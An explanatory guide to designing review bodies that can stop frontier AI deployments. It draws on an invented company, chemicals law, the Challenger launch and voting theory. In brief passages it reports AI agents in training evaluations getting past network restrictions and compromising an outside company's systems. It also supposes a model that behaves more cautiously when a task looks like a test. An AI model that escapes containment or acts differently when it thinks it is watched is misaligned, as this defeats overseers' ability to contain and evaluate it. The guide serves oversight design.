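# How to design and judge review bodies that can stop a high-stakes AI deployment

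## What a deployment gate is and who decides at each stage

A deployment gate is a point at which someone must make a decision, or a set period must pass, before an AI system can go into use or people can loosen their supervision of it. A company that builds frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) passes several gates between the start of training and public release, and mostly decides alone whether to proceed. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that outsiders at most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Governments have begun to set their own gates, including the United States with its 2026 reviews.

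In a deployment gate, someone with authority must allow a deployment unless they find a stated reason not to, and a separate body can then review that decision.

People often call a meeting a gate even if it can't stop anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on software agents that write code, offers a usable test, which is that a refusal must connect to an enforcement point so that it changes what can happen next. It also describes a gate that failed this test by accident when a required program was missing and the script that enforced the gate stopped working. A release committee also fails the test if its refusal is recorded in the minutes but an engineer can still switch the model on.

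### The running example and its terms

Tillbrook is an invented company that trains and sells frontier models. Under its release rule, the chief executive releases a finished model unless the risk is unacceptable. The review board, which is separate from her management team, may hold the release. Six terms describe this arrangement.

- *Deployment* is putting an AI system to use, whether inside the company, with selected partners, for the public, or by publishing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run). Tillbrook deploys a model on the day its own engineers start writing code with it, even if no customer sees it for months.
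- The *default* is what happens if nobody uses a power to decide otherwise. At Tillbrook, a finished model goes out.
- An *exception* is the stated ground on which a decision-maker may depart from the default. Tillbrook's is that the risk is unacceptable.
- *Discretion* is authority to choose between lawful options where the rule does not dictate the answer. Two chief executives could read the same test results, one releasing the model and the other refusing, and neither would have broken Tillbrook's rule.
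- The *first decider* is the person or body that decides before any review. Here it is the chief executive.
- A *review body* is a separate body that can examine the first decider's choice and advise on it, delay it, attach conditions to it or overturn it. Tillbrook's review board is one, with a power to delay.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines deployment more narrowly. It also counts internal use as deployment, but it uses a separate term, "model release", for giving others access to the underlying model. The wider meaning, which includes model release, suits a gate designer better because each of these steps can do harm and someone must decide whether to take it.

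Suppose Tillbrook finishes a model that is very good at finding flaws in widely used software. Its filters block most but not all dangerous requests. The chief executive needs a reason only if she refuses to release the model. She reads the results, judges the risk acceptable and sends the papers to the review board. If the board does nothing, the model is released. Because the board's only power is to hold a release, it can catch a wrongful release (a deployment that should have been stopped) but can't correct a wrongful block (a stopped deployment that should have gone ahead).

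Tillbrook also runs an AI agent that maintains its servers, and there the default is reversed. A technician must approve every change the agent proposes until someone decides to relax that requirement, and the review board examines any such decision. If everyone is too busy to act, the approval requirement stays in place, whereas a release would go ahead.

This second case is already common. Almost all the people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that the current default is a human in the loop, who approves what the system does, and many expected a move to a human who only watches. One of them, speaking about the energy industry, said the plan was to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. For another, who works on defence surveillance, national law settles the question by requiring human responsibility for lethal decisions.

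*READY or Not* (2026) offers a procedure for making this choice. An "oversight policy" specifies when an agent may act alone and when a person may step in. The method picks the cheapest policy that meets set limits on reliability and risk, freezes it, and then tests it on new cases. This is a more careful way to relax supervision than following a manager's hunch. But because the method minimises cost, it provides only as much protection as the limits require, and someone still has to choose those limits.

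### The decisions a gate can cover

The table lists seven decisions that can each have a gate, in the order a company usually faces them. The middle column shows who decides first at Tillbrook; other companies will divide the work differently.

| Decision | First decider at Tillbrook | Can Tillbrook take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing training | Head of research | Yes, except for anything the model did outside its test environment |
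| Internal use | Head of research | It can withdraw access; work the model has done remains |
| Limited release to selected partners | Chief executive | It can withdraw access; partners keep what they learned |
| Public release on Tillbrook's own servers | Chief executive | It can withdraw access; users keep the outputs |
| Publishing the weights | Chief executive | No |
| Relaxing oversight | Manager responsible for the system | It can restore the oversight; actions taken meanwhile stand |
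| Restarting after a pause | Whoever ordered the pause | Yes, by pausing again |

Tillbrook's two-sentence rule covers only releases. The review board also looks at decisions to relax oversight, but training, internal use and restarts have no gate. Real law has a similar gap. Legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), whereas drug companies must send trial protocols and results to the American regulator before and during testing. The gap matters because, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts, AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, including for AI research. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than on external release. Some written policies do cover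 internal use. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to those it has deployed internally, where the risk comes from a model getting round its oversight.

A gate can come even earlier, before training begins. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that governments first require a risk assessment before the largest training runs and eventually require preapproval, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. He also proposed a later "release gate", at which a regulator would either authorise deployment based on independent tests or require more tests, safeguards or training.

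Stopping a training run loses money and time, but it is otherwise about as reversible as these decisions get, provided that the test environment contains the agents. If agents get out, cancelling the run does not reverse what they have done to outside systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company.

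A company can easily switch off internal use of a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored access on a limited basis. The model therefore faced two gates in a row, one on internal use and one on restarting it.

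Limited release is now ordinary practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been releasing models to select partners first, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). While the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor use, cap it, revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The developer keeps these controls after a public release on the same servers, but has many more users to monitor. Public release is still not fully reversible, because other developers can train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this technique, known as distillation, can spread advanced capabilities even from closed models.

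Publishing a model's weights differs from other kinds of release because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The developer loses control of every downloaded copy, and anyone who has one can remove its safety features and share it. Ziosi and colleagues list the options when risk proves unacceptable as adding safeguards, halting the deployment, or recalling the model, but a developer cannot recall published weights.

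It matters whether a company treats hosted access and publication of the weights as one decision or two. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives dates for several releases. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after it opened hosted access. OpenAI published the largest weights of GPT-2 264 days after announcing the model. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out with their weights on the day of announcement, which leaves a review body no time to learn from hosted use before the weights are published, a step that cannot be reversed. However, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so many people who can download it cannot use it. That barrier falls as hardware gets cheaper, and the developer cannot control when.

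Oversight is often relaxed outside the laboratory, in a bank or hospital that has bought the system. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) gives the developer the strongest claim to decide whether a model is released and who gets its dangerous capabilities, and gives the organisation using it the strongest claim over concrete actions in its own business. A review board at Tillbrook could therefore examine the release of the server agent but have no say when a customer stops checking the agent's work.

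Restarting after a pause deserves its own gate because the system stays off until someone decides to turn it on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that after the Hugging Face incident the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks, held some larger runs back for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August. By OpenAI's account, it also stopped models in its research clusters from running where they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and customer-facing work had continued during the pause. OpenAI itself set the higher bar for restarting. A company in that position has idle machines and a delayed product, which is a good reason to have someone else check whether it has met its own conditions.

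### Review, audit, advice and appeal

Advice comes before a decision, and the person deciding is free to ignore it. Tillbrook's safety team gives advice when it tells the chief executive what the tests found.

An audit checks records or conduct against a standard and ends in a report. Rosenbacke and colleagues classify embedded evaluators, outside experts to whom a laboratory gives employee-level access, as auditors. The label fits if these evaluators can publish but not halt anything. They then have no power over the current decision, though their findings may well change the next one.

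An appeal begins when someone who lost asks another body to change the result, which works badly as a check on releases. The people whom a dangerous model would harm took no part in Tillbrook's decision and may not know about it, so nobody is there to appeal. The company would readily appeal against a hold, and Rosenbacke and colleagues include a fast right of appeal among the rules that any power to stop a deployment needs.

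In a review, a body examines a decision that the first decider has already made, and it doesn't have to wait for a complaint. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes a strong version, a veto body that would approve a deployment, require changes or refuse it within 30 days of receiving an assessment. A weak version may only have the power to advise. The deployment then goes ahead whatever the body concludes, so under the enforcement test above such a body is not a gate.

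### Why the person who wants to release should not check alone

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. In their account, these belong to different parties, and no structure connects them: companies build and decide, independent evaluators examine and warn, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. They define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene "while intervention can still alter the outcome".

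Tillbrook's chief executive directs the system's development and has the authority to stop it, but she is badly placed to check it, even if she is not reckless. She has spent the money, promised the product and watched competitors release theirs, so a finding of unacceptable risk would count against her own project. The evidence reaches her through people whose pay and promotion may depend on the release, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not. The rule makes this worse because she may refuse only if she finds a reason, and she is unlikely to find one if she does not look hard.

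*Final Authority in AI Governance* concedes to the defenders of company control that a frontier developer may see jumps in capability, or signs of misuse, that no customer could observe in time. That is a good argument for keeping the first decision inside the company, but it does not show that only the company should check that decision. Insiders can also miss what matters. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside board might have been slower still, since it would have depended on the same engineers to report the traffic.

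The historical evidence for separation is only suggestive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft and two crashes killed 346 people. They also cite Credit Suisse, whose supervisor had broad powers and had been concerned for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They picked these examples themselves, and three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. Rosenbacke and colleagues also say that the theory they draw on does not establish that their measures would work.

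The distinction between the ability to check and the authority to stop helps identify what a particular body lacks. An evaluator with full access but no power to halt a release lacks the authority. Tillbrook's review board could have the opposite problem. It may hold any release, but if it reads only the chief executive's own summary of the tests, it has no independent way of knowing which releases to hold.

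## Setting the default and wording the exception

Tillbrook's rule is "release unless stopped". The company could adopt the opposite rule, "no release until cleared", and keep the same staff, tests and review board. The two rules would produce different results only when the evidence was thin or the board didn't have time to read it.

Under "release unless stopped", the burden of proof (the duty to produce enough evidence or lose) falls on whoever wants to stop the model. Tillbrook's board would have to find the danger itself, with less access than the engineers. Under "no release until cleared", the company has to show that the model is safe enough. If the tests are inconclusive, the first rule exposes the public to the unresolved risk, while under the second the company loses sales and its customers go without a useful product. If the board is understaffed or afraid to decide, the company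 can release the model under the first rule but not under the second.

A company that has to justify a release may write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Moving the burden of proof changes who has to look for evidence, but some of that evidence may not exist yet.

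Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues that the United States should adopt a mandatory clearance rule because it already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. The comparison with cars is weak, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly checks afterwards. Sexton accepts that a government agency can take years to act while frontier models come out every few months, and that a White House with power over releases could use that power for reasons other than safety.

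### The break-even risk

How likely must harm be before a release is a mistake? Let B be the benefit of a good release, L the loss from a bad one, and p the probability that this release is a bad one. On average, releasing the model is worth

(1 − p) × B − p × L

and holding it is worth zero. Releasing is therefore better only when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L, which rearranges to

p < B / (B + L).

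If B is 1 and L is 99, the limit is 1/100, or 1%. A model with a 2% chance of causing that loss should not be deployed, even though it would probably do no harm.

Nobody knows L precisely. If it is 9, the limit rises to 10%, and if it is 999, the limit falls to 0.1%. A review board also has to measure both B and L against what would happen if the model stayed unreleased. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, Tillbrook's release adds less harm, and probably less benefit too. Any company can make this argument about its competitors, so the board should want evidence of the rival's plans before it accepts a lower L.

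Suppose the board may stop a release only on proof that harm is more likely than not, the usual standard in civil lawsuits. With B at 1 and L at 99, it would have to let through every model with a risk between 1% and 50%. At 10%, the average result of a release is 0.9 − 9.9, a loss of 9. The civil standard suits cases where the two mistakes are about equally bad, because B / (B + L) equals one half only when B equals L.

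A drafter can keep the "more likely than not" standard but apply it to the level of risk. The rule could require the board to show that the risk of harm probably exceeds 1%, which is far easier than showing that harm will probably occur. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, also includes a test that weighs benefit against risk.

### What waiting is worth

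A board can usually also wait for another test. Suppose that a new test catches 80% of bad models and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, and that Tillbrook's model has a 0.5% chance of being bad. That is below the 1% limit, and releasing the model now is worth 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.50. If the board waits and releases the model only if it passes, the result is worth

0.995 × 0.9 − 0.005 × 0.2 × 99 ≈ 0.80.

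Waiting gains about 0.30 before subtracting the loss from delay. If each month of delay loses a twelfth of B, the board should wait for any result that will arrive within about three and a half months. The board can therefore be right to hold a model whose risk is already below the limit.

The same test would not change the board's decision on a model with a 5% risk. Even a pass would lower the estimated risk only to about 1.2%, and the board would still hold the model. Tillbrook would need a better test or a safer model.

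Waiting matters most before a company publishes a model's weights, since it cannot take them back.

### The 2016 change in United States chemicals law

Until 2016, American chemicals law allowed new chemicals by default. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and the company could start production if the EPA did not act in that time. The agency dropped about 80% of chemicals from review, which let them onto the market, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

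These reviews were fast but shallow. Companies did not have to test a new chemical before filing and generally didn't, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. EPA instead used models that predicted toxicity from similar molecules. It could order tests only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that production and exposure would be substantial, so it often needed evidence before it could require companies to produce more. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, objected that EPA treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that a chemical was safe. EPA defended its models by saying they raised false alarms more often than they missed dangers, though only limited validation studies supported this. An earlier GAO report, *Toxic Substances Control Act*,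 had found that the reviews were timely but did not ensure a full assessment of a chemical's risks before it was sold.

Since 2016, EPA has had to make a finding on every notice. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a company can start production without restrictions only if EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". EPA must restrict or prohibit the chemical if it finds that:

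- the chemical presents an unreasonable risk;
- the chemical may present one;
- the available information is insufficient; or
- production will be substantial, with substantial release into the environment or human exposure.

If EPA misses its deadline, it normally refunds the company's fees and still owes a finding, and the company keeps waiting.

EPA completed 2,267 notices under the new rule up to April 2025.

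| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |
| Prohibited, or held until the company supplies information | 23 | 1% |

A federal appeals court later threw out nine of the 23 orders in the last row. For comparison, EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 40,151 premanufacture notices since 1979 and 1,729 consent orders, which set conditions on a chemical, a rate of about 4%. The new default has produced many more conditions and very few refusals.

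It has also coincided with long delays. GAO found that typically fewer than 10% of the reviews EPA completed from 2017 to 2022 met the 90-day limit. The National Law Review, drawing on the same work, reports that between 53% and 90% took 181 days or more. The backlog was still 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Sixteen of the 19 manufacturers interviewed for GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reported delays, and six said the process favoured existing chemicals over new ones. The sample is too small to generalise from, and GAO did not check every claim. Still, the complaint about favouring existing products applies to AI, because holding back a new model can keep an older, less safe one in use.

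Companies also file fewer premanufacture notices. They submitted 568 to 659 a year in fiscal years 2010 to 2015, but 167 to 196 a year from 2019 to 2024. Applications for the low-volume exemption, an easier route, fell too, so companies did not simply switch to it. The new rule may have deterred some companies, but EPA's figures do not show why filings fell.

The default explains only part of the delay. EPA estimates that the amendments increased its workload about fivefold. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told senators in March 2026 that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left in the past year, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). A designer who moves from "release unless stopped" to "no release until cleared" should budget for a finding in every case,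 including the easy ones.

The chemicals statute also departs from the break-even calculation. EPA must judge risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", which leaves out the benefit, B. A chemical that would make a medicine cheaper gets the same test as one that would improve a floor polish. This rule protects the reviewer from exaggerated claims of benefit, but it will block some releases that are worth their risk.

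### The burden of proof before the Challenger launch

People can reverse the burden of proof in one meeting without changing a written rule. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was well below freezing. On the coldest earlier launch, when the boosters' rubber seals were at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked past some of them, and the engineers did not want to launch at any lower temperature.

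NASA managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it. During the break, a senior Thiokol manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died.

The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, published its report in June 1986. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of a normal flight readiness review. Lund testified that they had tried to prove the motor would not work but could not. Their evidence cast serious doubt on whether the boosters were ready, which would normally have been enough to stop the launch.

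Stronger evidence was available, but the engineers had not presented it. The commission compared all the earlier flights and found seal damage on all four with seals at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If Thiokol had needed to show that the seals would work in the cold, someone would have had a reason to make that comparison.

Tillbrook could meet the same problem if its chief executive asks the board, the night before a release, to prove that the model will cause harm. Before discussion starts, the chair can guard against this by reading out what has to be proved and who has to prove it. The minutes should record both.

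### Choosing the words of an exception

Tillbrook's board "may" hold a release, so it can find that a model is too dangerous and still allow its release. If the rule said "shall", the board would have to hold the model after that finding. The chemicals statute combines the two words. EPA "shall" act against an unreasonable risk, but it may choose between a proposed rule and an order, and it restricts the chemical only as far as necessary. Under "shall", a board might avoid making a finding that would force it to act, so the word works better when the board must make a finding in every case.

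A drafter also has to choose between an open standard, such as "unacceptable risk", and a list of grounds. An open standard can cover a danger that nobody foresaw, but companies can't tell in advance what will count. Sexton criticises the government's June 2026 suspension of access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 as unpredictable in this way. Sexton says officials acted on another company's report of a way round the model's safeguards, without any systematic evaluation, and later lifted the suspension without explaining why.

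A list is more predictable but will miss some dangers. The chemicals statute reduces this problem by making insufficient information a separate ground for restriction. An AI company should adopt the same ground, because it lets a board act on doubt without having to claim proof.

Small differences in wording can change most outcomes. Richard Engler, a chemist who spoke for an industry coalition at the March 2026 hearing, blamed the phrase "may present unreasonable risk" for leading EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals, including some on its own list of safer ingredients. Beveridge & Diamond counted only 13 "not likely" findings in roughly the first half of 2026, and every other completed review ended in a "may present" finding. Almost any chemical may present a risk under some conditions, so a cautious official can nearly always justify that finding.

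A Senate draft would loosen wording elsewhere in the statute, changing the phrase used for exemptions from "will not present any unreasonable risk" to "is not likely to present an unreasonable risk", according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*. Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought substantive changes were unlikely before the current Congress ended.

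A numerical threshold gives outsiders something to check. In aviation, the American regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for the whole industry. AI companies mostly set their own thresholds, which describe what a model can do but don't specify how likely harm is. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others use a series of thresholds that each require stronger safeguards. Many leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. The margin is meant to allow for later gains in capability, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and users who get round the safeguards.

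Applying a numerical limit can also involve a good deal of hidden judgment. Tillbrook's staff would estimate the probability of harm knowing which estimates would allow the model's release. They would also have to decide whether the limit applied to each risk or to all of them together. Four independent risks of 0.4% would each pass a 1% limit, but the chance that at least one causes harm is about 1.6%. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' safety frameworks often include nothing about how to combine risks.

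Any fixed rule will sometimes fit a case badly. A full review of an urgent security fix, for example, could leave users exposed for weeks. Companies may also abandon a rule they find too rigid, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. British law requires public bodies to be willing to consider exceptions. The usual solution is to exempt unusual cases, but exemptions may become common. Between June 2016 and April 2025, EPA completed reviews of 2,499 exemption applications and granted 79% of them. There were more of these applications than full notices. If Tillbrook allows exemptions, someone outside the team that wants the release should grant them, and the rule should limit how many the company can use each year.

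### Two new versions of Tillbrook's rule

The first new version keeps release as the default but lists the grounds for a hold:

> The chief executive may release a finished model unless the review board holds it. The board shall hold a model if a required test is missing, if a known way to bypass its safeguards still works, or if the estimated probability of serious harm, doubled to allow for error, exceeds 1%. The board may hold a model for up to 30 days for any other reason it states in writing.

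The second requires clearance:

> Nobody may release a model until the review board has found in writing, based on evidence from the company, that the probability of serious harm is below 1%. The board may attach conditions.

Suppose Tillbrook's model for finding software flaws has completed every required test. Engineers have blocked the known ways around its filters, and the company estimates a 0.4% chance of serious harm. But in the last week, testers notice that the model sometimes behaves more cautiously when a task looks like a test. Nobody knows whether it is less cautious in ordinary use. If it is, the estimate is too low.

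| Situation | Original rule | Listed grounds | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board does nothing | Model goes out | Model goes out | Model stays in |
| The board is worried but has no proof | Board may hold it, with no time limit | Board may hold it for 30 days | Model stays in until the company resolves the doubt |
| The behaviour later proves harmless | Any delay depends on the board | Delay of up to 30 days | Delay lasts until the company can show this |

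The list is too weak here. Doubling 0.4% gives 0.8%, so the board has no duty to hold the model, and after 30 days the model is released even if nobody has explained its behaviour. The clearance rule handles this uncertainty better. Under it, the board could still allow a monitored release to a few partners if it found that the risk of doing so was below 1%.

Without the odd behaviour, and with an estimate of 0.6%, the list would be stricter than the second version. Under the list, doubling the estimate gives 1.2%, which requires a hold. The second version has no safety margin, so the board could clear the same model. Tillbrook should add the margin to the clearance rule.

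The list also needs a ground that requires a hold whenever the board cannot tell from the evidence whether the risk is within the limit. With both repairs, an attentive board would reach much the same result under either version, and the main remaining difference would be what happens when the board fails to act. Release by default may be tolerable for a hosted model that Tillbrook can withdraw. The company should require clearance before publishing weights, because it could not undo a release that happened only because the board was late.

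## Calculating what a second decision-maker adds

Both versions of Tillbrook's new rule depend on the review board to catch bad models that the chief executive misses. The board will also stop some good models, and because most proposed releases are good, even a low rate of wrongly stopping them can cause large losses.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models organisations whose members all make mistakes. Every project is either good or bad. Each member who reviews a project votes yes or no, and is more likely to vote yes on a good project than on a bad one. In a hierarchy, a project needs every member's approval, and each member sees it only after the one below has approved it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and a project that one member rejects goes on to the next.

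If each of n members approves a certain kind of project with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently, the project's chance of getting through is

pⁿ in a hierarchy, and

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ in a polyarchy.

Suppose two members each independently approve 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If both must approve a project (a hierarchy), they let through 81% of the good projects and 4% of the bad. If either can approve it alone (a polyarchy), they let through 99% of the good and 36% of the bad. Sah and Stiglitz found that hierarchies do relatively better as the share of bad projects rises or as each bad project does more damage.

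Tillbrook's gate is a hierarchy of two, since a model is deployed only if the chief executive releases it and the board lets it through. It would become a polyarchy if the company could take a refused model to a second board and needed only one board's approval.

### What one reviewer adds

In this example with invented figures, 5 of 100 proposed releases are bad. The company passes 95% of the good models and 30% of the bad ones. An independent reviewer then passes 90% of the good models it sees and 20% of the bad ones.

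| | Good models | Bad models |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 95 | 5 |
| Company passes | 90.25 | 1.5 |
| Reviewer also passes | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Reviewer stops | 9.0 | 1.2 |

Review prevents 1.2 bad releases and blocks 9.0 good ones. It is worthwhile if the harm from a bad release is more than about 7.5 times (9.0 / 1.2) the benefit of a good one.

The break-even calculation used a benefit of 1 and a loss of 99, well above that ratio. On those figures, the company deciding alone would produce a net loss of about 58 (90.25 − 148.5) and would do better to release nothing, because about 1.6% of the models it passes are bad and the break-even limit is 1%. Adding the reviewer cuts that share to about 0.4% and turns the loss into a gain of about 52.

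If the reviewer relies on the company's evidence and passes 70% of the bad models that the company has passed, it stops only 0.45 bad models while still blocking 9.0 good ones. That raises the ratio to 20 good models blocked for each bad one stopped. With a loss of 99 per bad release, review still helps, but the overall result is a net loss of about 23.

Tillbrook could easily mistake this weak reviewer for the strong one. The weak reviewer passes 70% of the bad models that got past the company, but those are only 30% of all bad models. If it would have refused every bad model that the company refused, it passes 70% of 30%, or 21%, of bad models overall. The independent reviewer passes 20%, so a trial on a representative set of bad models would barely distinguish the two. Tillbrook should instead test a prospective reviewer on cases its own staff got wrong.

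These ratios are calculated as if every hold were final. If a good model is instead released two months late, and loses a twelfth of its benefit for each month of delay, the 9.0 holds do as much harm as losing 1.5 good releases. The ratio for the independent reviewer then falls from 7.5 to about 1.25. Examinations also use resources, which raises the ratio. The reviewer examines nearly 92 models to stop 1.2 bad ones, and if each examination uses resources worth 2% of a good release's benefit, the ratio for final holds rises from 7.5 to about 9. Reviewing only some cases would save some of those resources.

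### Three reviewers and a voting rule

Sah and Stiglitz also analysed committees, in which all n members examine every project and at least k must approve it. The chance of approval is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. For a majority of three this comes to p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Three independent reviewers with the same accuracy as before would pass 97.2% of good models and 10.4% of bad ones by majority. If each had a veto, they would pass 72.9% and 0.8%.

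The next table applies these rules to the models the company has already passed. The last column uses a benefit of 1 and a loss of 99 and leaves out the cost of the reviewers.

| Arrangement | Good models released | Bad models released | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90.3 | 1.50 | −58 |
| One reviewer | 81.2 | 0.30 | +52 |
| Three reviewers, one approval enough | 90.2 | 0.73 | +18 |
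| Three reviewers, majority | 87.7 | 0.16 | +72 |
| Three reviewers, each with a veto | 65.8 | 0.01 | +65 |

The majority makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer. Giving each reviewer a veto prevents another 0.14 bad releases but blocks another 22 good ones, so it is better than a majority only if the harm from a bad release is more than about 152 times the benefit of a good one. Tillbrook might reasonably use a majority for hosted releases, which it can withdraw, and vetoes for publishing weights.

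Sah and Stiglitz show that a committee should require more approvals when the projects that reach it are worse. A larger committee should also require more approvals, though not one more for every member added. A committee costs more than a hierarchy because every member examines every project, but its members can work at the same time. If a company loses money each week it waits for a decision, three parallel reviews may be cheaper than three in a row.

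The improvement from one reviewer to a majority of three is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group is right more than half the time, and they err independently, a majority is right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With members who are right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2%, and a majority of eleven 98.8%. If each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less accurate.

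Engineers have a similar theorem about building reliable systems from unreliable parts. Sah (1991) notes that complete reliability takes an infinite number of parts, and therefore an infinite cost.

### When reviewers share their errors

The theorem fails if the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of the bad models behave well in the standard tests and badly in use, and all three reviewers read only the results of those tests. All three then pass every one of these models. Suppose also that each reviewer still passes 20% of bad models overall, so checking the reviewers one at a time would show no change.

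| Rule | Bad models passed, independent errors | Bad models passed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Each has a veto | 0.8% | 10.1% |

The veto has now lost most of its protective effect. A thousand reviewers with vetoes would still pass 10% of bad models, and would block nearly every good one. If the reviewers' errors on good models remain independent, giving each reviewer a veto now beats majority voting only when the harm from a bad release is more than about 490 times the benefit of a good one, up from 152 times. Tillbrook would gain more by having one reviewer run different tests than by adding a fourth reviewer who reads the same results.

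Unanimous agreement can be a bad sign. *When Consensus Acquits* points out that the standard theory assumes judges receive independent evidence, and examines what happens if someone may have captured the court. An honest court and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when every judge votes the same way. The paper defends a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to an acquittal. A review panel shouldn't hold every model its members unanimously approve, since most models are good. But if it has approved twenty releases in a row without dissent, its chair should find out whether the members reviewed the models independently.

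### Unanimity and strategic voting

The calculations so far assume that each reviewer votes according to what she has seen. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that sensible jurors may not do this when a conviction must be unanimous. If each reviewer has a veto, releasing a model is equivalent to convicting, because both need every vote.

Suppose one of Tillbrook's three reviewers sees a warning sign. On her evidence alone, the model has about a 12% chance of being bad, far above the 1% limit. But her veto changes the outcome only if the other two approve. If they each voted based on their own evidence and both approved, the chance that the model is bad falls to about 0.65%, so she should approve it too.

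The other two can reason in the same way, which makes each approval less informative. In the stable outcome, where no reviewer could do better by voting differently, each reviewer ignores a warning about 6% of the time. Bad models then get through 1.6% of the time instead of 0.8%. The damage is small here because the panel is small. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, under every voting rule except unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent person shrinks towards zero as the jury grows. Under unanimity, it never falls below a fixed level.

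Sah and Stiglitz had earlier concluded that members would vote honestly if each was more likely than not to approve a good project and to reject a bad one. However, they compared voting with one's evidence only to voting against it, and did not consider approving regardless of the evidence, the option that tempts the reviewer here.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six on a jury-like task, some under majority rule and some under unanimity. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information indicated innocence. The theory of strategic voting predicted individual votes fairly well but group decisions less accurately.

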